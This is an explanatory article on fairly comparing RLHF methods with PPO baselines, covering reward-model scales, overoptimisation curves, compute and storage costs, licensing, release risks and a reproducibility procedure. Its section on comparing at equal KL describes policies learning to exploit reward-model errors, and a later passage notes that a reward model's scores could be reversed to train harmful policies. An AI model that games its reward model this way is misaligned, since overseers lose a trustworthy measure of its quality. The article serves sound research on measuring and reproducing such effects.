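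The size of the gaps also depends on the training labels. Suppose one group of annotators prefers response A to response B 90% of the time, while a second, less consistent group prefers it 70% of the time. A reward model that fits the first group perfectly scores A higher by $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx2.2$ points, while one that fits the second group perfectly scores it higher by only $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. Both models score the same two responses, so a lead of 2.2 points under one model doesn't necessarily indicate a larger difference in quality than a lead of 0.85 under the other.

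Scoring both methods with the same reward model puts their scores on the same scale. But if one method used that model in training, its policy may have learned to exploit the model's errors, so researchers should test with a different reward model.

### Comparing methods at equal KL

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured how policies come to exploit a reward model. Human judgements would have been expensive, so they treated one large reward model as the true measure of quality. They labelled pairs of responses with it, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then trained policies with PPO against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

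They found that the true score for PPO followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

A higher $\alpha$ means faster early gains, and a higher $\beta$ means quality peaks sooner. Policies generally reached a higher true score when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

Two methods can follow different curves, so the winner may depend on where each one stops. As an invented example, suppose a new method has $\alpha=1.0$ and $\beta=0.40$, while PPO has $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.25$:

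| KL | New method's true score | PPO's true score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.25 | New method |
| 9 | 1.68 | 1.58 | New method |
| 16 | 1.78 | 1.81 | PPO |
| 25 | 1.78 | 1.99 | PPO |
| 64 | 1.35 | 2.24 | PPO |

The curves cross at a KL of about 14, so the new method ranks first if the two are compared only at a KL of 9, and PPO ranks first if they are compared only at 25. Stopping the methods at different KLs can be even more misleading. The new method at a KL of 9 beats PPO at a KL of 4 by 0.43 points, which is more than its lead at any equal KL in the table.

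The full curves also let readers apply their own criterion. Someone who wants the best responses, whatever the KL, would compare the peaks, which are 1.79 for the new method and 2.26 for PPO. To preserve the starting model's other abilities, a reader might instead cap the KL at 9 and choose the new method.

Two methods can reach the same KL with different amounts of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that PPO used far more KL than Best of N to achieve a similar improvement. A policy can also increase KL without affecting quality, for example by switching to equally good phrases. A method that scores lower at equal KL may therefore still produce the best model.

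"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that changing the strength of PPO's KL penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given KL divergence from the initial policy. A stronger penalty acted like stopping training earlier. If that holds in another setting, two PPO baselines with different penalties may lie at different points on the same curve of true score against KL, and a new method could beat one and lose to the other.

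### Which results can be scored again

Scoring problems often come to light after publication, and whether anyone can correct the results depends on what the team saved:

| Change to the evaluation | Copied score | Saved responses | Saved weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| New judge or answer extractor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Different treatment of ties or length | No | Yes | Yes |
| New prompt template, temperature or token limit | No | No | Yes |
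| New test questions | No | No | Yes |
| KL from the starting model | No | No | Yes, with the starting model |

If a provider withdraws a judge, a new judge can score both models from their saved responses alone. In Lyu's study, rescoring the stored answers required no reinforcement learning and ran on an ordinary processor.

Leaked test questions are a harder problem, because a model's old responses to them don't show how it would do on new questions. A team needs the model's weights to test it on new ones. This is why Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release both their models and the individual responses behind their scores.

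Comparing scores copied from different papers is risky even when the original tests are still available. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a review of reinforcement-learning methods, removed an earlier compilation of reported gains because the papers' models, data, budgets and scoring rules differed too much for a valid ranking. A table of PPO scores from different RLHF papers has the same problem.

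Being able to rescore responses is a strong reason to use released PPO checkpoints instead of copied PPO scores. It isn't a reason to avoid rerunning PPO, because a team that does so can also publish its weights and responses for others to test under a new judge. Rescoring also can't correct for differences in training, such as weaker preference data behind the released model.

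## What rerunning and releasing cost

Rerunning PPO mainly takes GPU time, and releasing a PPO model mainly takes disk space. For models with a few billion parameters, GPU time costs far more than disk space, and researchers' time can cost more than either. The figures below are calculated estimates, except where a named team measured a run.

### The compute for one run

In the largest PPO runs by Huang and colleagues, for example, the policy, value model, reward model and frozen SFT model each have 6.9 billion parameters. A run has a million episodes, each with room for 512 tokens of Reddit post and 53 tokens of summary.

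A forward pass, which runs text through a model, takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training adds a backward pass to calculate the gradients, which brings the total to about six. Each episode needs four forward passes, because the policy writes the summary and the other three models then process it. PPO trains the policy and the value model on each episode four times, which makes eight training passes. With $N$ parameters per model and $T$ tokens, the number of operations is

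$$C=T\,(4\times2N+8\times6N)=56\,TN\approx2.2\times10^{20}.$$

An H100 GPU has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. If eight of them average 40% of that speed, the run takes about 19 hours, or 153 GPU-hours.

The training passes account for 86% of the operations. Training on each batch once instead of four times would cut the total by almost two-thirds, but PPO's clipping would then never take effect, so the team would be testing a different baseline.

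Training a new SFT model and reward model for each seed adds only about 40 minutes, calculated by the same method, so repeating the whole pipeline takes about 3% longer than repeating PPO alone.

DPO also needs little compute. One pass over the 92,858 preference pairs that Huang and colleagues used would take about 34 minutes on the same machine, roughly 1/33 of the time PPO takes. A team that has invented a method like DPO may therefore use far more compute on its PPO baseline than on the method itself.

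### Why real runs take longer

The 19 hours assume that all eight GPUs stay busy. Generation makes this difficult because a GPU must read all the policy's weights from memory for each new token. With 512 responses spread over eight GPUs, each GPU extends 64 at a time. The arithmetic for adding one token to all 64 takes about 0.9 milliseconds at peak speed, but reading the 13.8 GB of weights takes about 4 milliseconds. Over the whole run, these reads add up to about seven minutes for 53-token summaries but would take more than two hours for 1,000-token responses, and real software is slower than this.

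In *OPPO*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured GPU utilisation below 40% during generation. They also note that the reward model can't score a response until the policy has finished it, and that a few long responses can delay a whole batch.

Memory is another limit. Training in mixed precision takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two each for the weights and gradients, four for a more precise copy of the weights, and eight for the optimiser's two running averages. Huang and colleagues' software splits most of this across the GPUs but keeps a full copy of the 16-bit weights on each one. By this count, the policy and value model need about 52 GB per GPU, and the frozen SFT model and reward model would add 28 GB, filling an 80 GB H100 before it had processed any text. Huang and colleagues moved the two frozen models to the computer's ordinary memory, which takes extra time whenever the program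 needs them.

Yan and colleagues' standard PPO setup, which used the TRL library, took 4,300 minutes (about 72 hours) on eight H200 GPUs to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to its final reward on Stack Exchange questions. That is nearly four times the estimate above, for only about 67,000 responses. A 3-billion-parameter model took 13,000 minutes, or nine days, on eight older A100s.

These responses were probably much longer than Reddit summaries, so we can't tell from the times how far off the 19-hour estimate is. But PPO can waste a lot of time. When Yan and colleagues had the reward model start processing responses before they were finished, and carried slow responses over to the next step, the two runs took 2,300 and 5,200 minutes and reached the same rewards.

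Huang and colleagues' public training logs are a better check on the 19-hour estimate because they record how long each run took. A team planning a rerun should base its budget on those times.

### The price of seeds and searches

GPU prices depend on how a team rents. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed H100 rentals at $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At these prices, the estimated costs are:

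| Plan | PPO runs | GPU-hours | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 153 | $420 | $540 |
| Four seeds | 4 | 613 | $1,680 | $2,160 |
| 16 settings, then four new seeds of the best | 20 | 3,070 | $8,400 | $10,800 |
| 16 settings with four seeds each | 64 | 9,810 | $26,900 | $34,600 |

If a run takes three times as long as estimated, all of these costs triple. The table excludes the new method, which needs its own search and seeds.

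Some providers charge more. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 and its H200 price from $4.50 to $5.40 on October 1. At the new H200 price, Yan and colleagues' 72-hour run would cost about $3,100. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's prepaid blocks of eight H100s at $5.97 per GPU-hour.

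GPU prices may also change after a team sets its budget. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity had sold out. Even a team with enough money may therefore have to wait for GPUs.

Searching over 16 settings on a 1-billion-parameter model and then training four seeds at 6.9 billion would take about 970 GPU-hours instead of 3,070. But the best settings may differ between model sizes, and half of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs collapsed.

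Another option is to run all 16 settings for a quarter of the episodes and finish only the best four, which takes as much compute as seven full runs. But a run that later overoptimises can look good at that point, especially if the team ranks the runs by reward.

Reusing a checkpoint avoids almost all of this. By the same count, running a 6.9-billion-parameter policy on 600 test posts takes seconds of computation. The user also has to download 13.8 GB and pay for the judge. Ten teams that each carried out the 20-run plan would spend about $84,000 in total at the lower price. A released PPO model could save much of that money, but its makers would bear the cost of releasing it.

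### Storage

Weights stored at 16-bit precision take two bytes per parameter, so the size of a release is easy to estimate. The estimates for Huang and colleagues' three model sizes and four seeds are:

| Saved files | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| 36 final SFT models, reward models and policies | 257 GB |
| 12 final value models | 86 GB |
| 20 intermediate policies from each of the 12 PPO runs | 1.7 TB |
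| One resumable training state per PPO run | 1.4 TB |
| 20 resumable training states per PPO run | 27 TB |

The last two rows use 16 bytes per parameter for both the policy and the value model. Software that doesn't save the gradients needs about 14.

The first three rows total about 2 TB, which is cheap to host. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* listed up to 10 TB of public storage with a PRO account in June 2026. CostBench's *All Hugging Face Plans & Pricing* (2026) lists that account at $9 per month in August, or $108 per year. Rerunning PPO for all three sizes and four seeds would take about 950 GPU-hours and cost $2,600 at $2.74 per hour, enough to pay for the account for 24 years.

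Full training states cost more to host. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced in February that users can buy extra public storage from $12 per TB per month. A team would need a PRO account and a 20 TB add-on, at about $3,000 per year, to publish 20 resumable states from every run. If the team kept only the last state of each run, the files would fit within the PRO allowance and others could still continue the training.

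Free accounts are less dependable. Hugging Face offers them public storage on a "best-effort" basis and asks users to upload large models only if they will be useful to others, as measured by downloads or likes. It gives storage grants for important open-source work, but applicants have to show evidence such as downloads or citations. A new set of intermediate checkpoints has neither, and few people may download it even if someone later uses it to settle a dispute about a baseline.

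Hugging Face also recommends keeping each file below 200 GB and allows none above 500 GB. One resumable state at 6.9 billion parameters is about 221 GB, so the team would need to split it to stay within the recommended size. An account owner who runs out of space may delete old files, which Hugging Face warns cannot be recovered.

### Researchers' time

Ivison and colleagues took a few weeks to get PPO working. If a researcher's time costs $100 an hour, including overheads, three weeks of one person's time would cost $12,000, more than the GPU time for the 20-run plan at the lower price. A team that starts from working code can save much of that, but it still has to adapt the code to its own model and data and check that it still works.

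Releasing models takes time too. Three days spent writing instructions and testing them on another machine would cost $2,400. Answering users' questions for an hour a week would cost $5,200 a year, about 48 times the price of the PRO account. These hours are guesses, but storage would still cost less even if they were several times too high.

If a team skips this work, its users have to do it, as they do with CarperAI's reward model, which has no README. Good instructions can also go out of date. OpenAI lists Python 3.7 on Ubuntu 18.04 as the supported platform for its summariser, but Python's developers stopped supporting Python 3.7 in 2023. A container preserves the old software environment, but the software may not run on new GPUs, as happened with OpenAI's 2019 code.

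A team can limit its workload by saying that it will not provide support. It should still publish a script that loads the model, along with a sample prompt and the expected response, so that users can check whether they have set up the model correctly.

### Licences on models and data

A team may not have the right to publish its PPO model. Huang and colleagues could release complete weights because the Pythia models they used have a permissive licence. Meta licensed the original LLaMA for research but didn't allow researchers to redistribute it, and a PPO model trained from LLaMA contains a modified copy of its weights.

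AlpacaFarm, a 2023 project that used simulated annotators to compare RLHF methods, had this problem. Its developers released the difference between each trained model and LLaMA:

$$\Delta=\theta_{\mathrm{trained}}-\theta_{\mathrm{LLaMA}}.$$

If a weight was 0.120 in LLaMA and 0.123 after training, the released file contains the difference, 0.003. Someone with a licensed copy of LLaMA can add these differences to its weights to recover the trained model.

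Releasing only the difference respects the licence, but users then need exactly the right version of the original model, in the right file format. The confusion over Beaver's base model shows how easily someone could add the difference to Llama 2 by mistake, which would produce a useless model. If the original becomes unavailable, only people who already have a copy can use the difference.

Training data can also carry restrictions. Some dataset licenses forbid commercial use, and some AI companies forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. This matters for RLHF because many preference datasets contain responses or labels from commercial models. It is often unclear whether such terms apply to weights trained on the data, and a university's legal review may take longer than the training did.

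A team that wants to release its baseline should therefore check the base model's terms before training. Choosing an unrestricted model may mean using a weaker or older one.

### Anonymous review and commercial secrecy

Many machine-learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but public files can reveal them. For example, the web addresses of Huang and colleagues' training logs include the first author's name. Authors can upload the files through an anonymous account, but they also have to remove names from the logs, code and file paths.

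Promising a release after acceptance is simpler, but reviewers then have to judge the PPO baseline without testing it, and authors have less reason to finish the release once the paper is published. Until the release, a team can store about 2 TB of files privately on Hugging Face for about $28 per month, including the PRO account.

Companies have a stronger reason not to release their checkpoints. If a company releases a reward model trained on its private preference data, a competitor can train its own policy against that model and get much of the benefit of the labels without paying any annotators. Releasing the company's policy reveals less about the data, but others can still train on its responses.

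Even a model's responses can reveal how it was trained, as OpenAI's summaries revealed the EOS trick. A company that wants to keep such details secret may therefore withhold responses as well as weights.

A company may legitimately withhold a model for secrecy, but this weakens its claims about PPO because outsiders can't check them. It can partly address this by running the same PPO code on public data and releasing the resulting model. This would show that the code works, but not how well PPO does with the company's own data.

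### Models that are easier to misuse

A complete release can include models that are less safe than the final policy. In Xu and colleagues' comparison with Beaver, for example, the SFT model gave safe responses less than half as often as the PPO model. Publishing the SFT model and early PPO checkpoints would help researchers study how the safety training worked, but it would also give people models that are more likely to help with harmful requests.

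Reward models can also be misused. If a reward model scores harmless responses higher, someone can reverse the sign of its scores and use PPO to train a policy that produces harmful ones. Some baselines are themselves harmful models that researchers trained deliberately to test defences.

Releasing a checkpoint often adds little danger. Anyone who can download a base model can also fine-tune it on harmful examples, and a 1-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts offers little to someone planning an attack. This argument is weaker for a highly capable model, or for a reward model trained on detailed expert judgements about dangerous subjects, because either would be hard to make from public materials. A team should consider what each file adds to what people can already get, and may decide to publish the final policy while withholding the early checkpoints.

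### Releasing part of the material

With gated access, people have to request a download and accept conditions. Approved users can run every test that a public release allows. But the testing is less independent, because the team can turn down a critic or a competitor, and a reviewer who applies may reveal their identity. The team also can't control copies after the download, so gating slows misuse more than it prevents it.

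Adapters make checkpoints smaller. The team trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original weight matrix, which stays fixed. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has $16\times(4096+4096)\approx131{,}000$, or 0.8% as many. At that ratio, an intermediate checkpoint of a 6.9-billion-parameter policy takes about 110 MB instead of 13.8 GB.

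Releasing only adapters can also let a team share what it trained when it isn't allowed to redistribute the base model. But users still need that base model, and the team has to train with adapters from the start. PPO with adapters may perform differently from PPO that updates all the weights, so a team that chooses adapters only to make the release smaller may weaken its baseline. Releasing only adapters also doesn't prevent misuse by anyone who has the base model.

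Publishing only the responses takes hardly any space. At about four bytes of text per token, 600 summaries of 53 tokens each take roughly 130 KB. Responses from all 240 intermediate policies in the storage table would take about 30 MB, compared with 1.7 TB for the policies themselves. Other researchers can score the responses with a new judge, but they can't test the model on new prompts or continue its training.

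If such a release includes each token's log probability under both the policy and the SFT model, and the responses were sampled at a temperature of 1, readers can estimate KL and compare methods at equal KL without having either model. The log probabilities add only about 250 KB for 600 summaries. Readers can't check them without the weights, so they have to trust that the team calculated them correctly.

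A team can also keep the weights private and let other people prompt the model through an online service. They can then test it on new questions, which saved responses don't allow, and the team can block harmful requests. But the team has to pay for GPUs for as long as the service runs. It can also change or withdraw the model, and outsiders may have no way to confirm that the service still runs the model from the paper.

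## How to run a comparison others can check

A team can use a released PPO checkpoint and a rerun in the same study, because comparing them can expose errors in either one. The procedure below starts with the checks that need the least compute, so the team finds simple mistakes before it starts many training runs. It works best for a task such as TL;DR, where researchers have released a PPO policy together with its SFT model, reward model, code and logs.

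### Score the released checkpoint

The team first tries to reproduce the checkpoint's published win rate with the original judge, instructions, test prompts and sampling settings. It can't guess these settings, because they vary widely between papers. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the test settings for 21 reasoning models, with temperatures ranging from 0 to 0.7 and answers per question from 1 to 64. The team should also score the SFT model to see whether PPO improved on it.

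If the new score differs from the published one by more than chance can explain given the number of test prompts, the team may have the wrong file, prompt template or judge. A matching score makes these errors unlikely, but it doesn't show that the checkpoint represents PPO fairly. Its makers may have tuned PPO badly or released the luckiest of several runs.

If the original judge is no longer available but the checkpoint's makers saved its responses, the team can have a new judge score those responses and a fresh set from the checkpoint. The two sets should get about the same win rate.

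### Rerun the code and match its curves

Next, the team runs the released code unchanged, starting from the released SFT and reward models. It plots reward, KL and response length against the number of responses generated, and compares the curves with the original logs.

Each curve helps locate a different kind of error. If the rewards differ before the first update, the cause is probably the reward model, the prompt format or the sampling, because the policy hasn't changed yet. If KL starts at zero in both runs but rises at different rates, the team should check the optimiser and the KL penalty. A difference in length suggests the two programs handle the end token differently.

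The comparison requires the original numbers, because published graphs can be hard to interpret. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec et al., 2024) reviewed learning curves in well-known reinforcement-learning papers. The shaded band around a curve could mean one standard deviation, half of one, the full range of runs or a 95% confidence interval, and some papers didn't define it. Some curves were probably smoothed, with no mention of it in the paper.

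If the original logs cover several seeds, the new curves should mostly stay within the range of the old ones. They don't have to match exactly, because harmless software differences also change the numbers slightly. For example, Huang and colleagues found that moving the padding from one side of the text to the other changed their largest reward model's average score by about 0.0005.

If the team plans to use its own PPO code for the main comparison, it should run that code with the same settings and check that it reproduces the same curves. This can catch bugs in the new code, but not mistakes that both programs share. Two overoptimised runs can also have matching curves, so the team still needs to check the win rates.

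### Train both methods from the same models

The team then trains PPO and the new method from the same SFT model, with the same reward model and training prompts. It gives both methods the same search budget and publishes the plan in a dated file before the search begins. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* is a useful minimum for the final report: the range of settings considered, the method for choosing among them, and the exact number of training and evaluation runs.

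This step prevents differences in data or starting models from determining the result, and it makes a neglected baseline easier to spot. It can't correct for months of informal work on the new method before the search. A shared reward model may also suit one method better than the other, which the team can test only by repeating the comparison with a different reward model.

### Repeat the runs and report all of them

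Once the search has chosen the settings, the team trains each method with several new seeds. The plan should state how many seeds to use and what counts as a collapse, such as a final win rate below the SFT model's. Otherwise, the team could dismiss a bad result as a broken run after seeing it.

Repeating runs with different seeds shows whether one method's lead could be due to chance, and reporting every run stops a team from hiding failures. Repeated runs can't reveal a bug that affects all of them equally, and a few seeds can easily miss a rare collapse.

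### Compare at several KL values

The team saves policies throughout each run and measures each policy's win rate and its KL divergence from the shared SFT model. It can then compare the methods at the KL values set in the plan as well as at the end of training. This shows whether one method leads only because its training stopped at a better point.

A judge that favours long responses can still distort the whole curve, so the team should also compare responses of similar length. Huang and colleagues did this for their PPO and SFT models. The PPO summaries were generally longer, but they still had the higher win rate among summaries of similar relative length.

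### Publish enough to repeat the work

The release should include:

- the exact command, settings, seed, software versions and hardware for every run
- unsmoothed logs, including those from collapsed runs
- all test responses, the judge's instructions and its individual choices
- the SFT model, reward model, value models and policies, if the licences allow it

Hardware belongs on the list because it can affect training even when the settings stay the same. *Open RL Benchmark* describes an older reinforcement-learning program, moolib, whose learning curves varied markedly between hardware configurations even though the settings were identical.

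Publishing these files lets other people find errors that the team missed. But they may not look, so before publishing, the team should ask someone outside the project to follow the instructions on a different machine.

### A worked disagreement

All figures in this example are invented. A team has a new method for training summarisers with 2.8 billion parameters. It scores each model on 2,000 posts, which gives a margin of error of about two points:

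| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT model | 45% |
| Team's PPO run | 54% |
| New method | 61% |
| Released PPO checkpoint | 63% |

The new method beats the team's PPO run by seven points but trails the released checkpoint by two. If the team had used only one of these baselines, it could have reported a clear win over PPO or a small loss, depending on which one it chose.

The team scored the checkpoint at 63%, close to its published score of 64%, so the judge and the test prompts are unlikely to explain the nine-point gap between the two PPO models.

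The team then runs the released code, starting from the released SFT and reward models. The resulting policy scores 62%, and the training curves match the original logs, ending at a KL of 15. The recipe therefore works on the team's machine. The team's own PPO code uses the same settings and starting models, but its run ends at a KL of 34.

To find the difference, the team gives both programs the same saved responses. The released code assigns one summary a log probability of −30, while the team's code assigns it −41. Both programs sample at a temperature of 0.7, which means dividing the model's raw token scores, or logits, by 0.7 before turning them into probabilities. The team's code divides by 0.7 when it generates text but not when it calculates the probabilities for training.

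The mistake weakens the KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Suppose training has raised one token's logit by 0.7 relative to another's. When sampling at temperature 0.7, the log odds between the two tokens change by 0.7/0.7 = 1, but the faulty code counts a change of only 0.7. In an informal test, Huang, Liu and von Werra left out the temperature scaling and found that KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

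After fixing the bug, the team tries eight settings for each method. The search for PPO picks the published settings. The team then trains four new seeds of each method:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 61% | 60% | 62% | 59% |
| New method | 62% | 61% | 63% | 31% |

PPO now averages 60.5%, so the bug accounts for roughly 6.5 of the nine points. The released checkpoint still scores 2.5 points higher. The makers' logs show that they trained four models, which scored 64%, 61%, 60% and 60%, and released only the first. The remaining gap is therefore probably due to luck and selection.

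One of the four runs of the new method collapsed. The other three average 62%, which is 1.5 points above PPO (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.7). With the collapsed run included, the new method averages 54.3%, about six points below PPO.

The saved policies add another result. These are averages for the runs that didn't collapse:

| KL from SFT model | PPO | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53% | 57% |
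| 10 | 58% | 61% |
| 15 | 60.5% | 62% |

If scores vary as much between runs at lower KL as they do at the end, chance would not easily explain the leads of four and three points. The team can report that, when training succeeds, its method improves summaries more than PPO does while the model stays close to the SFT model, but not that it produces a better final model. It also has to disclose that one run in four collapsed.

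Different results would have suggested other causes. If the released checkpoint had scored 55% in the first check, the team would have examined its prompts and judge. If the unchanged code had produced a model that scored 54%, the code might have been a different version from the one that trained the checkpoint, or a newer software library might have changed the code's behaviour.

### A version with one PPO run

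A group that has enough compute for only one PPO run should choose a task for which several complete PPO runs already exist. Huang and colleagues' release, for example, includes four complete sets of 2.8-billion-parameter models. The group can then use its own run to check whether the released code reproduces one of the logged runs.

It then trains its new method four times, once from each SFT model and its matching reward model, and compares each result with the PPO policy from the same set. Because the two policies in each comparison share an SFT model and a reward model, variation from those stages mostly cancels out.

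Suppose the SFT, reward-model and reinforcement-learning stages each add a variance of 1 to the final score. The difference between two runs that share nothing then has a variance of 6, while sharing the SFT and reward models reduces it to 2. Over four comparisons, this lowers the standard error of the average difference from about 1.2 points to 0.7. With four pairs, the average lead still has to be about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the pair differences to be significant at the 5% level.

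The group may then make some claims but not others:

| Claim | Justified? |
|---|---|
| This model beats this PPO model under this judge | Yes, with enough test prompts |
| The new method beats this PPO recipe on this task | Yes, if the average lead over the four pairs is significant |
| The new method beats well-tuned PPO | No, because the group didn't tune PPO |
| The new method collapses less often than PPO | No, because four runs are too few |

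The second claim also requires the group to choose the new method's settings before looking at the test results. If the group tried many settings for the new method but only the published ones for PPO, it should report this next to the result.

If no suitable release exists, the group has one PPO run of its own and can make only the first claim. It can still make that comparison precise by using more test prompts, which take little compute compared with training. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when he expanded it from 36 samples to 500. Verma trained models on one or a few GPUs with rewards from programs, not with PPO and human preferences, but small tests have the same problem in both settings.

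### Shared logs

Outside RLHF, researchers already share baseline runs. *Open RL Benchmark* contains nearly 25,000 logged runs, which took about 72,000 hours in total. Each run comes with its settings, library versions, seed and exact command. For runs from CleanRL, a tool prints the commands to install the right libraries, download the original script and run it again.

Its creators want researchers to reuse these data instead of rerunning baselines. In one example, they tested a change to PPO's value model, which normally learns from a mixture of observed rewards and its own predictions. They used existing PPO runs as the baseline, retrieved the code and commands, changed the value model to learn from observed rewards alone, and trained three new runs in each of 15 environments. The change made PPO worse on Atari games and had little effect on the other control tasks. Yuan and colleagues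 got better results with a similar change on long reasoning problems.

The collection mostly covers games and simulated control, but the same online account hosts logs from Huang, Liu and von Werra's reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code. RLHF teams could add their own PPO runs in the same way. Logs alone wouldn't be enough, though, because researchers can't apply a new judge to a learning curve. The creators also acknowledge that libraries use different names and evaluation methods, and that the collection doesn't track versions of runs as developers do with code.

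### What conferences require

NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist and rejects papers without one before review. In the checklist, NeurIPS asks for the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce the main results, explicitly including baselines. It also asks how authors chose their training settings, what their error bars measure, and whether the project used more compute than the paper reports, for example on failed runs.

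Authors may answer "no" to questions on the NeurIPS checklist if they give a reason, and NeurIPS tells reviewers that such answers are typically not grounds for rejection. Papers must provide some reasonable way to reproduce their results, such as a released checkpoint or detailed instructions. No checklist question covers whether the baseline was tuned as much as the new method, so authors can answer every question honestly and still compare a carefully tuned method with PPO at its default settings.

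The conference also limits uploaded supplementary material to 100 MB. Code, settings and several thousand summaries fit easily, but a 6.9-billion-parameter policy is about 138 times the limit. Authors who want reviewers to test the PPO baseline have to link to it anonymously.

ICML asks for similar information in its 2024 guidelines, including error bars over random seeds and a README that explains how to reproduce the results. It also accepts "no" as an answer when the code is proprietary. In its recent author guides, ICLR encourages but doesn't require a short reproducibility statement.

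There is little evidence on how well authors follow these rules. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* describes the programme that brought the checklist to NeurIPS in 2019. In an early set of checklist responses, 87% of authors said they had clearly defined the statistics they reported, 2% said they hadn't, and the rest considered the question not applicable. These are the authors' own answers, so they don't show how many papers another team could reproduce.

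Conferences can also reward researchers who check results. In 2026, NeurIPS added a track for reproducibility studies that the journal TMLR has already accepted. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites both successful and failed reproductions, so researchers have a reason to publish a rerun that only confirms an earlier PPO result. However, the studies must concern papers published since 2025, so a study of only Huang and colleagues' or Xu and colleagues' 2024 results would not qualify.

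### Remaining objections

Supporters of reruns could object that this procedure limits tests of new methods to old models, because the fullest PPO releases use Pythia or Llama 2. To test a newer model, the team would have to repeat the matched training on it, usually without a released PPO checkpoint to check its code against.

They could also object that the team with the new method still trains the baseline, and may not look hard for bugs in PPO even if it declares its budget. Having an independent group tune PPO would address this better, if one were willing.

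Supporters of released checkpoints would probably object most to the amount of compute required. The worked example needed 13 PPO runs after the faulty one: one to check the released code, eight for the search and four for the final comparison. With 6.9-billion-parameter models, those runs would take about 2,000 GPU-hours by the earlier estimate. Many groups use checkpoints because they don't have that much compute.

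Researchers who favor reusing checkpoints could argue that if every team trains its own PPO models, papers will still have different baselines. Publishing the runs solves this only if later teams use them, and they have little reason to do so if reviewers expect a new PPO run in every paper.
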